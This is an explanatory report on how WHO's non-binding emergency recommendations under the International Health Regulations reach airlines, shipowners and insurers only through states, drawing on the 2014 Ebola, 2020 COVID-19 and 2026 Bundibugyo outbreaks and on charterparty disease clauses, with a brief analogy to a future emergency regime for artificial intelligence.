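# International emergency recommendations addressed to states when private firms are the key actors

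## Whom does an international health emergency recommendation bind?

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the treaty under which governments report and respond to disease that spreads across borders. Almost every state is a party, and the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, administers them. In a serious outbreak, WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) and advise governments on what to do. But companies run most of the things this advice concerns. Airlines decide whether to fly to a country with an outbreak, shipping companies decide whether to call at its ports, and insurers decide whether to cover them. An international emergency regime for artificial intelligence would face the same difficulty, because companies train the models and own most of the computers that run them.

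On 17 May 2026, the Director-General declared a PHEIC over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the better-known Ebola virus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. In the declaration, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), WHO asked national authorities to work with airlines and other transport and tourism firms so that they "do not exceed WHO's advice on international traffic". Airlines are not parties to the IHR, so WHO could not instruct them. It instead asked governments to persuade them, and governments were free to ignore the request.

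### From an outbreak to a recommendation

Article 6 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) requires a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may amount to a PHEIC. The government does this through its National IHR Focal Point, an office it designates. WHO may also consider reports from other sources, which could in principle include a company, but Article 9 requires it to seek verification from the government concerned before acting on them. WHO sends the information it has to States Parties and, where appropriate, to intergovernmental organisations, and the focal points pass it on to other parts of their own administrations.

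Article 1 defines a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and that may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General decides whether an event qualifies. Article 12 lists what he must consider: the information from the affected state, the scientific evidence, the risks of harm to health, international spread and interference with international traffic, and the advice of an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The declaration of 17 May addressed each element of the definition in turn. WHO counted eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the Congolese province of Ituri. Two more confirmed cases, with no apparent link to each other, had been reported in Kampala within 24 hours, which showed that the disease had spread internationally.

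The Director-General normally declares an emergency after the committee has met. This time he declared it before convening the committee, which had never happened before, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat*. Paragraph 2 of Article 12 allows this order. If he and the affected state agree that a PHEIC is occurring, he then asks the committee for its views on the recommendations.

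Those temporary recommendations are a separate instrument, which the Director-General issues under Article 15 once a PHEIC exists. They lapse after three months unless he extends or modifies them. Under Article 17, he must consider, among other things, the views of the states directly concerned and whether a less restrictive measure would protect health equally well. Article 18 lists measures he can recommend. For people, these range from no specific measures, through medical examination and quarantine, to refusal of entry; for cargo and conveyances, they include inspection, disinfection and refusal of departure or entry.

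The unusual order of events in May 2026 therefore left a gap of five days. The PHEIC existed from 17 May, but the committee did not meet until 19 May and the temporary recommendations did not come out until 22 May. In the meantime, WHO issued a list headed "WHO advice", which included the sentence about airlines. Article 1 reserves the words "recommendation" and "recommended" for temporary and standing recommendations under the Regulations (standing ones deal with continuing risks outside an emergency), so the request about airlines was not a recommendation as the treaty uses the word.

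### What a government owes when it goes further

Even a proper temporary recommendation does not bind governments. The Regulations bind their parties, but Article 1 defines the temporary recommendations that the Director-General issues under them as "non-binding advice". Article 3 affirms that states have the sovereign right to legislate in pursuit of their own health policies, though they should uphold the purpose of the Regulations when they do. In the recent round of amendments, one proposal from governments would have removed "non-binding" from the definition, but it failed.

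Article 43 still gives the advice a legal consequence. A state may take additional health measures, which go beyond what WHO advises, only if they protect health at least as well as WHO's recommendation would and do not restrict traffic or intrude on people more than reasonably available alternatives. The state must base its decision on scientific principles and on the available evidence of a risk or, if that evidence is insufficient, on the available information, including WHO's.

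Under Article 43, a state has a heavier duty when a measure that goes beyond WHO's recommendation also significantly interferes with international traffic. Significant interference generally means refusing entry or departure to travellers, goods or conveyances, or delaying them, for more than 24 hours. The state must give WHO its public health rationale and the relevant scientific information, and must inform WHO of the measure within 48 hours of putting it into effect. The state must also review the measure within three months. WHO can ask the state to reconsider, but it cannot fine a state that refuses or strike the measure down.

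Firms have no such duty. If a government bars all flights from an affected country for a month, Article 43 applies and WHO can demand the reasons. If the government instead leaves the route open and every airline that flew it pulls out, travellers and cargo are just as stuck. But no State Party has implemented a measure, so nobody has to give WHO a rationale, and WHO cannot formally ask anyone to reconsider.

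Many governments own airlines, which complicates this a little. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state-owned company's commercial decision is an act of the state only if the government directed it or the company was exercising public authority when it made the decision. A state-owned airline's decision to drop a route because its crews refuse to fly it therefore probably falls outside Article 43 as well.

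### Where the treaty mentions operators

The IHR include transport companies under the term "conveyance operator", which Article 1 defines as a natural or legal person in charge of a conveyance, or that person's agent. A conveyance is an aircraft, ship, train, road vehicle or other means of transport on an international voyage. An airline fits this definition, but an insurer that withdraws cover from the airline's aircraft does not, because it is not in charge of a conveyance. The Regulations have no other category for the insurer.

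Under Article 24, the main provision, States Parties must take "all practicable measures" to ensure that conveyance operators comply with the health measures that WHO has recommended and the state has adopted. They must also ensure that operators inform travellers of those measures and keep their conveyances free of sources of infection. These duties fall on the state. If the government declines to adopt a recommended measure, which it may, the operator has nothing to comply with. The sentence of 17 May would not even have counted as a WHO recommendation, because Article 1 defines "recommended" narrowly.

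Article 24 is a poor fit for a government that wants to keep airlines flying. The Regulations define a health measure as a procedure applied to prevent the spread of disease or contamination, which covers disinfecting a cabin but not selling tickets to Kinshasa. Article 2 does make avoiding unnecessary interference with traffic and trade part of the Regulations' purpose, so a government that accepts WHO's advice against suspending flights arguably owes some effort to get its airlines to follow it. But advice against a measure is hard to describe as a measure, and "practicable" leaves each government to judge how much effort is enough. Article 24 seems designed to make operators do things on board and at the airport, and does not cover whether there should be a flight.

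Annex 4, on the technical requirements for conveyances, is worded differently, with the operator as the subject of the sentence. Conveyance operators "shall" facilitate inspections of the cargo and the conveyance, medical examinations of people on board, and other health measures under the Regulations. They must also provide the public health information that a State Party requests and the health documents that the Regulations prescribe.

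Ship officers and pilots in command have duties of their own. Under Article 28 they or their agents must tell the port or airport control about any sign of infectious illness on board, as early as possible before arrival. Under Article 37 the master of a ship fills in a Maritime Declaration of Health before the first port of call in a state's territory, and under Article 38 the pilot provides the health part of the Aircraft General Declaration.

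These duties work through the state in practice, although the sentences read as if international law placed them directly on private persons. The parties to the treaty are states, and it contains no procedure by which WHO could bring a claim against an airline or punish a captain. Articles 37 and 38 let each state decide whether to require the declarations. A captain who fails to report a sick passenger answers to the port authorities under that country's law. In the United States, a federal regulation, 42 C.F.R. § 71.21, requires the master of a ship or the commander of an aircraft bound for the country to report deaths and certain illnesses on board to the quarantine station. Some constitutions give treaties direct effect, and a court in such a country might apply Annex 4 without a further statute, but it would do so under the national constitution, and national officials would still carry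 out the inspections.

National law also binds carriers when a government departs from WHO's advice. In August 2026 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued an order to prevent the introduction of Ebola disease into the country. CDC (2026) cited another section of the same federal regulations, § 71.40, which concerns suspending the right to bring people in from designated countries, and gave itself thirty days to judge whether the risk had changed. In interim guidance for American health departments, CDC (2026) said that travellers, including Americans, who had been in the DRC within 21 days of their flight would not be allowed to board commercial flights to US destinations, so airlines would have had to refuse them boarding regardless of the IHR.

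### What the 2024 amendments changed

Governments amended the Regulations in 2024, and the amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025 for the states that had not rejected them. WHO applied the new text in the 2026 outbreak. In its declaration of 17 May, it found that the event did not meet the criteria for a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert that the amendments created. A PDF of its 22 May recommendations (WHO, 2026) also links to the edition of the Regulations that includes the amendments.

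The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations in July 2025, and Italy and Israel also announced rejections. The earlier text continues to apply to states that rejected the amendments. However, the United States also left WHO in January 2026, so it is doubtful whether even the earlier text still binds it.

The editions differ little for airlines. Temporary recommendations remain non-binding, and under Article 43 it is still only states that can be asked for a justification. The amended Article 24 clarifies that the measures operators must follow include those for embarkation and disembarkation as well as those on board, but it is still states that must make operators comply, and only with measures the state has adopted. Under a new paragraph in Article 18, WHO is to take into account the need to facilitate travel, particularly by health workers, and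 to maintain international supply chains. This change comes closest to the airline problem because both depend heavily on commercial carriers, but it governs how WHO drafts its advice to states and gives WHO no new way to address a carrier.

### What happened to the request about airlines

WHO's sentence about airlines on 17 May 2026 was almost the same as one it had used in July 2019, during an earlier Ebola epidemic in the DRC. In 2019 the sentence was part of the temporary recommendations, but in 2026 it appeared in the interim advice, in the part for states that had no cases and did not border a country with cases. Just above it, WHO stated that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade, since such measures usually come from fear and push people towards unmonitored border crossings.

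WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), which contains the temporary recommendations issued five days later, on 22 May, omits the request that governments restrain their airlines and does not explain why. WHO may have preferred to keep to what states themselves do. The tone of the whole passage on travel also changed, so WHO may simply have dropped the request when replacing the old template.

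The replacement wording was more restrained and more precise. WHO did not recommend that states bordering an affected country suspend flights or waterway routes "at the time these temporary recommendations are issued", or that they deny entry to travellers and conveyances. Its advice to states further away was nearly the same but did not mention waterways. Both groups were to report to WHO any measure they adopted that affected international traffic. The same text also asked them to discourage travel to the areas with documented cases. A government could allow flights and discourage travel at the same time, but an airline that lost bookings as a result would have had a commercial reason to cut the route, and no recommendation addressed that reason.

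The text of 22 May also mentions operators, but in another role. WHO asked neighbouring states to involve them in the health contingency plans of airports and ports, to arrange with them for early warning of suspected cases on board, and to obtain information from airlines for tracing contacts. It asked more distant states to coordinate with the transport sector for similar purposes. Article 24 and Annex 4 are designed for requests like these, which concern a sick passenger on a flight that is already operating. A technical note, WHO's *Implementation of border health and international travel-related temporary recommendations* (2026), followed on 26 May. It explains how to carry out the travel recommendations in states that did not border the affected areas. WHO intended the note for States Parties, but it also contains guidance for conveyance operators.

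The list for the affected states, the DRC and Uganda, did not advise against suspending flights. It asked for exit screening, a ban on international travel by patients and their contacts, and, as elsewhere, reports on traffic measures. The next day Uganda suspended all flights to and from the DRC. The Uganda Civil Aviation Authority's notice *S04/26 Bundibugyo Ebola Virus Disease (BUEVD) Health Measures for Entebbe International Airport* (2026) presents the suspension as a government directive. Whether the suspension contradicted the recommendations depends on how one reads them, since Uganda was on the list of affected states but also borders the DRC. Article 43 is less ambiguous. If the suspension counts as an additional health measure, the government must give WHO its reasons for stopping flights for more than 24 hours, but the airlines that obeyed the directive have no obligation to WHO.

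The epidemic had grown enormously by the time the Emergency Committee met again on 18 August. WHO (2026) counted 5,815 confirmed cases and 2,788 deaths by 26 August, almost all of them in the DRC. The Director-General kept the PHEIC in place and issued new recommendations on 24 August. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) describes these, too, as being for "subsets of States Parties". The text that allAfrica (2026) republished marks each item as new, modified or extended compared with May. Only the DRC remained in the group with community transmission. The new items for its government included immigration procedures to let foreign responders enter and leave quickly, and customs procedures to speed up imports of supplies. Both depend on somebody being willing to carry the responders and the supplies.

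On 28 August WHO still advised against any restriction of travel to, or trade with, the affected countries. A few days later ATTA (2026), a trade body for African tourism, told its members that WHO had explicitly recommended against flight suspensions. This is second-hand evidence, but it agrees with WHO's own advice.

The request about airlines was certainly gone from WHO's recommendations by 22 May. There is no sign that WHO has revived it since, though it is not established whether it returned in August. WHO's summary of the new recommendations on 28 August mentions outbreak control, cross-border collaboration and surveillance, but not airlines. The headline of the next update, on 27 November, was about security and faster research (WHO, 2026).

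## What did airlines do when WHO advised against stopping flights?

Airlines stopped flights during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, at the start of COVID-19 in 2020 and in the Bundibugyo outbreak of 2026, although WHO advised governments against travel restrictions each time. An airline's announcement often does not make clear who made the decision. Some airlines decided alone, some agreed to a request from their own government, and some obeyed a government order. Others dropped a route because another country's entry rules would have left their crews unavailable. It matters who decided because Article 43 applies only to governments' measures.

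### West Africa, 2014

The first airlines suspended flights before WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on 8 August 2014. ASKY, a regional airline based in Togo, stopped flying to Monrovia and Freetown, the capitals of Liberia and Sierra Leone, on 29 July. Four days earlier, Patrick Sawyer, an American who worked for Liberia's Finance Ministry, had died in quarantine in Nigeria after travelling there on ASKY flights through Ghana and Togo. *West African airline suspends flights amid Ebola* (Paye-Layleh, 2014) reported that Liberia had not been requiring health checks on departing passengers. ASKY said it wanted to keep its passengers and staff safe, and it promised to keep flying to Guinea, with screening.

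That promise may not have lasted. The Associated Press's *Amid Ebola, some airlines have canceled flights* (28 August 2014) lists ASKY among the airlines that had suspended flights to Guinea. The agency may have mixed up the routes, since it did not mention ASKY's July suspensions. It also listed Nigeria's Arik Air under Guinea, although according to reports from late July, Arik was stopping its flights to Liberia and Sierra Leone.

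Emirates halted its Guinea flights on 2 August, and British Airways suspended flights to Liberia and Sierra Leone on 5 August, initially until the end of the month. British Airways cited the "deteriorating" health situation and the safety of its customers, crew and ground teams. There is no sign that a government asked either airline to stop, although the government of Dubai owns Emirates. All four airlines stopped flying there before 8 August, so they were not going against any temporary recommendation at the time.

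Korean Air, however, acted after WHO had published its advice. On 14 August it announced that it would drop its three weekly return flights to Nairobi from 20 August, to prevent the spread of Ebola. Kenya had no cases and did not border any affected country, as CIDRAP's *WHO pushes back against Ebola-related flight bans* noted, though WHO had urged it to take extra precautions because many people travelled between it and the affected countries. Also on 14 August, WHO repeated that the risk of catching Ebola on a flight was low. It also complained on Twitter about the flight suspensions, because its staff and other health workers needed a way into the affected countries to save lives.

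Kenya Airways also suspended flights, but the Kenyan government appears to have made the decision. The Associated Press listed the airline only as having suspended Liberia and Sierra Leone, whereas *Flight Bans and the Ebola Crisis* (Ferrell and Agarwal, 2018) says the government ordered the freeze. The Standard's *Kenya Airways resumes West Africa flights banned due to Ebola* supports this, reporting that the airline resumed the flights only after Kenyan health officials lifted their ban. 50skyshades ran the same Reuters story as *Kenya Airways Resumes West Africa Flights*, dated 25 September 2015, so the suspension lasted about thirteen months. The routes had brought in tens of millions of dollars a year.

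Air France stopped its Freetown flights on 27 August at the French government's request, as the airline itself stated. *Ebola zone countries isolated as airlines stop flights* (Johnson 2014), an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report, said that Air France kept flying to Guinea and Nigeria. Ferrell and Agarwal give a different account, in which more than 700 people signed a staff petition to stop the flights, the government then pressed the airline over both Guinea and Sierra Leone, and every large airline except Royal Air Maroc and Brussels Airlines left the region. On Guinea, the news reports from the time are more reliable, because they include the airline's own statement and because the Associated Press still found Air France flying to West Africa in October. The petition does suggest that staff, as well as the government, pressed for the suspension.

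Brussels Airlines cancelled several flights in late August because it changed crews in Senegal, which had banned all flights from the Ebola countries. The stoppage was short. VRT NWS's *BA resumes flights to Ebola countries* (the "BA" is Brussels Airlines) describes a compromise under which aircraft would stop in Senegal only on the way out. The airline scheduled flights to Freetown, Monrovia and Conakry, the capital of Guinea, for that week, and agreed to carry 40 tonnes of medical supplies for the United Nations. Geert Sciot, a vice president of the airline, called the service a humanitarian duty. The Belgian government, which had drawn up its response plan partly with the airline, also supported the company.

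Royal Air Maroc kept its normal timetable, flying daily to Conakry and roughly every other day to Monrovia and Freetown. Its aircraft left Casablanca for these cities about 10 percent full. A spokesman called the company's approach "supportive rather than mercenary", but the Moroccan government owned the airline and had an official policy of solidarity with the region. *Europe, others weigh risks of West African flights* (Mchugh, 2014) reported that Ilham Kazzini, a senior vice president, gave that policy as a reason for flying and added that the UN and WHO had called on the company to keep its flights going. The airline said it had listened to this direct appeal, though it may well have flown anyway.

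By 28 August, twenty days after the declaration, Royal Air Maroc was the only airline with a regular service to Monrovia and Freetown. British Airways had just extended its suspension to the end of the year. Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's emergency operations, warned of "a super risk of the response effort being choked off", because there were too few seats to get people in and out and too little room for supplies. He said reluctant airlines were not solely to blame, since they had trouble finding safety-accredited hotels for their crews and faced restrictions on landing to refuel.

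WHO's $490 million response plan included a temporary air bridge to replace missing commercial flights. Aylward said it would cost $30 million instead of $15 million if it had to run for longer. The extra $15 million, about 3 percent of the plan, is a rough measure of what the missing flights cost, and it leaves out the effects of doctors and protective clothing arriving late. David Nabarro, the UN's envoy on Ebola, complained that week that the countries' isolation made the UN's work difficult. Ferrell and Agarwal go much further, claiming that the epidemic could have become a pandemic had Brussels Airlines and Royal Air Maroc left too. This is speculation, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that Ebola spreads by direct contact with the body fluids of someone who is already ill.

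Aylward assumed that the airlines' restrictions would end within a couple of weeks, but in October British Airways and Emirates were still staying away. The Moroccan, Belgian and French airlines were still flying.

### COVID-19, January and February 2020

In 2020 airlines began cutting flights to China before WHO declared an emergency, and the three largest US carriers announced full suspensions the day after it did. China had closed Wuhan to ordinary travel on 23 January. On 28 January United Airlines said it would cancel some China flights in the first week of February because demand had fallen sharply. The next day American Airlines said it would stop its Los Angeles flights to Beijing and Shanghai from 9 February, also for lack of demand. Both airlines still kept other routes to China open.

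British Airways went further on 29 January and suspended all its flights to mainland China, citing the British Foreign Office's advice the previous day against all but essential travel there. That advice was for travellers. The government had not told British Airways to stop flying, so the decision was the airline's own, although the advice must have made it easier to take and harder to avoid. The French government had made its 2014 request directly to Air France.

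WHO declared the PHEIC on 30 January and did not recommend any restriction on travel or trade. The same day, the Allied Pilots Association, which represents American Airlines' pilots, asked a court in Dallas to halt the airline's flights to China, and the union's president urged pilots to decline assignments there. That evening the US State Department raised its advice on China to its highest level, "do not travel". American stopped its remaining flights to mainland China on 31 January. It cited the State Department's advice and did not mention the lawsuit, but both had come the day before, so it is hard to know how much each contributed.

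Delta and United also announced full suspensions on 31 January. Both were to begin on 6 February, but Delta later moved its start to 2 February. These airlines, too, made the decision themselves, as the US government had not ordered carriers to stop. On 31 January President Trump signed a proclamation barring entry to most foreign nationals who had been in China within the previous fourteen days. It took effect on 2 February and applied to passengers but exempted aircrew. Italy, however, ordered a halt to air traffic with China at the end of January. Ethiopian Airlines kept flying to China through February despite criticism at home and elsewhere in Africa.

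The Chinese government strongly influenced when US airlines returned. The airlines had stopped flying to China by their own choice, but within five months a government limit was keeping them from resuming. China's aviation regulator had capped foreign airlines at the schedules they flew in mid-March, when the US airlines had no flights to China. China relaxed the rule after the US government threatened to shut out Chinese airlines. Delta resumed flights to Shanghai in June 2020 and United in July, both through Seoul, and American followed later in the year.

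### Bundibugyo virus disease, 2026

The Bundibugyo outbreak was still growing at the end of November. allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), a UN News report, gave 2,423 confirmed cases and 967 deaths in the DRC by 19 July and called it the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak on record. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 6,757 confirmed cases and 3,267 deaths by 7 September. RTTNews's *Ebola Death Toll In DR Congo Crosses 6,000* (2026) reported 12,254 cases and more than 6,000 deaths in eight provinces by 30 November. Only the West African epidemic was larger. No vaccine had been approved, though trials of two experimental ones were about to begin.

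Uganda had far fewer cases, but it had the airport that foreign airlines worried about. On 23 May Uganda Airlines stopped its flights between Entebbe and Kinshasa until further notice. Radio Generation's *Uganda Airlines suspends Kinshasa flights as Ebola outbreak escalates in DRC* (2026) reported that the airline said it had acted "as a precautionary measure" for the health and safety of passengers, crew and the public. The government banned DRC flights the same day, so the airline had no choice, although from its notice alone the suspension looked like a commercial decision. The government also stopped bus and boat crossings for thirty days.

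KLM suspended flights to Entebbe a week later because of third countries' travel restrictions. On 29 May it cancelled the flights due on 30 May and 1 June. It told passengers that some countries had restricted people who had recently been through Entebbe, "even though the area isn't currently seen as an active risk zone", as quoted in Pulse Uganda's *KLM cancels flights to Uganda*. The restrictions also applied to crew. Rukia Otema, KLM's country manager, said that the suspension would last two weeks and that pilots who flew to Uganda would be isolated for 21 days, according to Zawya (2026). KLM did not say which country would isolate them.

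The problem was worse for KLM because its pilots and cabin crew spent time in Uganda. ATC News' *KLM cancels flights to Entebbe* (2026) explained that the airline changed crews in Entebbe before the return flight to Amsterdam. For the next three weeks, those crews would presumably have been hard to assign to flights to some other destinations.

Brussels Airlines faced the same difficulty and kept flying. It said that US rules barred crew members who had been in the DRC or Uganda in the previous 21 days. The airline served Entebbe and Kinshasa as well as New York and Washington, and it promised "significant adjustments" to its rosters to keep all four routes running whenever possible. *KLM cancels Uganda flights due to Ebola restrictions*, by Parodi for Reuters, reported both airlines' plans. Another state's rules best explain KLM's decision, although Brussels Airlines found a way round them.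 The rules made Entebbe more expensive and awkward to serve, but not impossible.

One passenger could also be enough for an airline to break the rules. On 20 May an Air France flight from Paris to Detroit had to divert to Montreal because a traveller from the DRC had boarded "in error".

Emirates, which had stopped flying to Guinea in 2014, kept flying to Uganda in 2026. Its home country, the United Arab Emirates, however, stopped issuing new visas to Ugandans on 6 June and refused entry to travellers who had been in Uganda within the previous 21 days. The Ugandan health minister declared the country free of Ebola on 28 July, but the UAE kept the restrictions until 26 September (Pulse Uganda, *UAE finally lifts Ebola travel restrictions on Ugandans after four months*, 2026). In August the tourism businessman Amos Wekesa called on Uganda to ban Emirates until Dubai admitted Ugandans again,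 so the airline could have lost the route because of a dispute between two governments.

At least 15 countries restricted travel from Uganda at one point. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's Director-General, said in Kampala on 8 June that the restrictions were unnecessary and asked the countries to reconsider, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). He was addressing governments, which were mostly the right audience in 2026 because Uganda Airlines and KLM cancelled flights as a result of government measures. British Airways in 2014 and the US carriers in 2020, by contrast, had stopped flights without being ordered to.

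Flights still carried some risk. The Kenyan low-cost airline Jambojet reopened its Nairobi–Entebbe route on 1 October, after dropping it in 2020 because of COVID-19, according to Pulse Kenya's *Nairobi-Entebbe flights return* (2026). Two days later, the airline carried a Kenyan who had fallen ill while living in the DRC and had come to Kampala by road. He became Kenya's first confirmed case and died on 5 October. Jambojet said he had passed health screening before boarding, and it helped the authorities trace the other passengers. WHO still advised against restricting travel to Kenya, Uganda or the DRC, according to Pulse Kenya's *Kenya Ebola case*.

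Governments responded by tightening their rules. In late October, Uganda barred travellers who had been in the DRC from passing through the country, after a traveller who had left from Uganda tested positive in Nigeria (allAfrica, *Uganda*, 2026). On 30 October, Saudi Arabia banned its citizens from travelling to Kenya and stopped issuing visas to people coming from there (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). In November, Uganda threatened to penalise airlines that knowingly carried unauthorised or improperly documented travellers (Ojara, *Ugandan government threatens airlines with sanction in new Ebola guidelines*, 2026). Such a threat gives airlines a reason to be more cautious, although WHO had once asked governments to stop them from being too cautious.

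### What the lost flights did to the 2026 response

The Congolese government caused the clearest harm when, after the first cases, it suspended passenger flights to Bunia, the main airport in Ituri, and allowed medical and humanitarian flights only with special clearance. Nairametrics' *DR Congo re-opens airport at centre of Ebola outbreak* (2026) reported complaints from residents and aid agencies that this made it harder to bring in medical supplies and move staff. Fighting made the roads a poor substitute. In Africanews' *DRC's Bunia airport reopens* (2026), a passenger who wanted to bury her eldest brother said she had waited for the airport to reopen because the road was so insecure. The transport ministry announced the reopening on 1 June, with temperature checks and a ban on boarding with a fever.

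A few days later, health workers in Ituri were short of Ebola tests and protective equipment. CBS News' *In Congo, doctors face Ebola with little protection* (2026) attributed the shortage to both travel bans and conflict. Their effects are hard to separate, because the Bunia closure had only just ended and supplies that came by road had to pass through areas with armed groups. But neither cause is the same as an airline's decision to drop a route. KLM had cancelled its first Entebbe flight less than a week before, so that cancellation can hardly have caused the shortage.

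As the outbreak went on, conflict seems to have been a larger obstacle than the lack of commercial flights. In November the UN and other response agencies blamed fighting and displacement for the continuing spread, and said that late pay for health workers was slowing the response. Their statement, allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), also says that nearly 100 partner organisations and close to 2,000 treatment beds had reached the area by then, and that the number of laboratories had grown from two to more than two dozen. Scripps News' *Ebola death toll in Congo exceeds 6,000 as health workers endure attacks* (2026) reported that by the end of the month officials were pointing to attacks on health teams and to misinformation. The lack of commercial flights may have raised costs or delayed people, but it was not among the agencies'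 main complaints. In 2014, by contrast, WHO's head of emergency operations said the shortage of seats on flights endangered the whole response.

The table lists the main decisions, including those to keep flying. "Own decision" means there is no report of a government order or request to the airline.

| Carrier and route | Date | Who decided | Stated reason | Resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASKY: Liberia, Sierra Leone | 29 July 2014 | Own decision | Safety of passengers and staff | No date found |
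| Arik Air: Liberia, Sierra Leone | Late July 2014 | Own decision | Precaution against Ebola | No date found |
| Emirates: Guinea | 2 August 2014 | Own decision | Ebola concerns | Still suspended in October 2014 |
| British Airways: Liberia, Sierra Leone | 5 August 2014 | Own decision | Health situation; safety of customers and staff | Extended on 26 August to the end of 2014 |
| Korean Air: Nairobi | 20 August 2014 | Own decision | Preventing the spread of Ebola | No date found |
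| Kenya Airways: Liberia, Sierra Leone | August 2014 | Kenyan government order | Health ministry's ban | September 2015 |
| Brussels Airlines: Liberia, Sierra Leone, Guinea | Late August 2014 | Another state's rules (Senegal) | No crew change possible in Senegal | Within days |
| Air France: Freetown | 27 August 2014 | French government request | The government's request | No date found; Guinea flights continued |
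| Royal Air Maroc: Liberia, Sierra Leone, Guinea | Throughout 2014 | State-owned airline, in line with Moroccan policy | Solidarity; appeals from the UN and WHO | Never stopped |
| British Airways: mainland China | 29 January 2020 | Own decision, after government travel advice | Foreign Office advice | No date found |
| American: mainland China | 31 January 2020 | Own decision, after government travel advice and a pilots' lawsuit | State Department advice | Late 2020 |
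| Delta: mainland China | 2 February 2020 | Own decision | Concerns about the coronavirus | June 2020 |
| United: mainland China | 6 February 2020 | Own decision | Falling demand, for its first cuts | July 2020 |
| Congolese passenger flights: Bunia | May 2026 | Congolese government order | Containing the outbreak | Early June 2026 |
| Uganda Airlines: Kinshasa | 23 May 2026 | Ugandan government order | Precaution, according to the airline | No date found |
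| KLM: Entebbe | 30 May 2026 | Other states' rules | Entry restrictions on crew | Planned for mid-June; not confirmed |
| Brussels Airlines: Entebbe, Kinshasa | May 2026 | Own decision to continue | Rosters adjusted to US entry rules | Planned to continue |
| Emirates: Entebbe | June to September 2026 | Continued despite UAE entry ban | None reported | Never stopped |

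## What did shipping companies, cruise lines and insurers do?

Two companies often share the decision about where a cargo ship goes, whereas an airline usually decides for itself whether to fly to a place. The ship's owner employs the crew, while the charterer hires the ship and chooses its ports. Their contract, the charterparty, determines who may keep the ship away from an outbreak and who pays if it has to wait.

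### Who may refuse an infected port

There are two main kinds of charterparty. Under a time charter, the charterer takes the ship and its crew for a period, gives the orders and pays a daily sum called hire. It stops paying when the ship goes "off-hire", for instance because the engine fails. Under a voyage charter, the charterer pays for a single trip and gets an agreed time, called laytime, to load and unload. If loading and unloading take longer, the charterer pays the owner for the delay.

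The standard charter forms in use in 2014 had no Ebola clause, so lawyers relied on an older rule of English law under which a charterer may send the ship only to safe ports. Skuld's *Ebola virus* (2014), advice from a mutual insurer of shipowners, said a port would probably be unsafe if it exposed the crew to an imminent risk of infection that they could not avoid through appropriate measures. The owner could then refuse to go, and a time charterer would have to name another port. If the owner refused and the port turned out to be safe, the owner would lose the hire and owe damages.

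It was uncertain whether danger to the crew alone met that test. Hicks and Sandhu, lawyers writing in the *Law Gazette* in 2014, saw strong arguments on both sides, though they noted that English courts had traditionally looked at the physical safety of the ship and cargo, not the crew's health. An owner might also argue that an outbreak could leave too few healthy sailors to run the ship, endangering the ship itself.

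Who paid for a ship's time in quarantine could depend on whether the charter contained the word "whatsoever". In *The Apollo*, a 1978 case, port authorities in Liberia held up a ship for inspection after it arrived from Naples, where two crew members with suspected typhus had gone ashore. The charterers did not have to pay hire for most of the lost time because their contract suspended hire for any cause "whatsoever" that prevented the ship from working. Hill Dickinson's *Quarantine and the Ebola Outbreak*, a 2014 law firm briefing, warned that many charters lack that word and might give the opposite result.

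Under a voyage charter, the owner often bore the cost of delay. Laytime, the time allowed for loading and unloading, generally starts only after the master gives notice that the ship is ready. This normally requires free pratique, the health authorities' permission for contact with the shore, so the master of a ship held back over Ebola could probably not give valid notice. Some standard forms divide the risk differently. Under the tanker form Asbatankvoy, time in quarantine counts as laytime unless the authorities declare the quarantine while the ship is already on its way.

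WHO's advice played a small part in this. Mauritania, Gabon, Ivory Coast and Cameroon had closed their ports to ships from infected ports, although WHO and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, wanted trade to continue. Hill Dickinson thought the two agencies' positions might help establish the facts a court would consider when interpreting the contract. A shipowner had no duty to follow WHO's advice, but could have found it harder to convince a court that a port was dangerous if WHO disagreed.

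Some owners still stayed away. By August 2014 two bookings of bulk carriers for Guinea had reportedly fallen through, according to Reed Smith (2014), another law firm, and some lines had stopped shore leave and crew changes in the affected countries. In November Reuters reported that the Taiwanese company U-Ming was excluding calls to those countries and that Thailand's Precious Shipping was writing the same ban into its new charters. A freight manager at a commodities trader told Reuters that Ebola clauses had become very common and protected owners' earnings as well as crews.

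### The clause that BIMCO wrote afterwards

In January 2015 the shipowners' association BIMCO published its *Infectious or Contagious Diseases Clause for Time Charter Parties 2015* (2015), a standard clause modelled on its clauses for war and piracy. Under the clause, the ship need not go to any place that the owner or master, in their "reasonable judgement", considers an affected area. If either refuses to go, the charterer must send the ship elsewhere. If the charterer gives no new orders within 48 hours, the owner may unload the cargo at any port. The charterer keeps paying hire throughout and bears the extra costs.

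The clause defines an affected area broadly. A place qualifies if there is a risk of infection there, or a risk that some port will quarantine the ship for having been there. In 2014 Singapore required ships that had recently been in an infected area to wait at a quarantine anchorage. An owner with this clause could have cited such a rule as a reason not to sail to Guinea, even if the rule was overcautious and the crew could have stayed safely on board.

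The clause mentions WHO only in its rules for ships that do go to an affected area. Their owners must try to take reasonable measures that WHO recommends. Owners did not need a WHO declaration or recommendation to refuse to go, though BIMCO advised them to consult WHO's guidance, among other sources, before refusing.

When COVID-19 began, the tanker owners' association INTERTANKO went further in favour of owners. Its clause, published on 21 February 2020, let an owner refuse any port, country or region where in the owner's reasonable judgement there "may be a risk" of exposure (INTERTANKO, 2020). Boviatsis (2022) notes in *Legal assessment of BIMCO’s infectious or contagious diseases (IOCD) clauses* that the industry also used BIMCO's Ebola-era clause during the pandemic.

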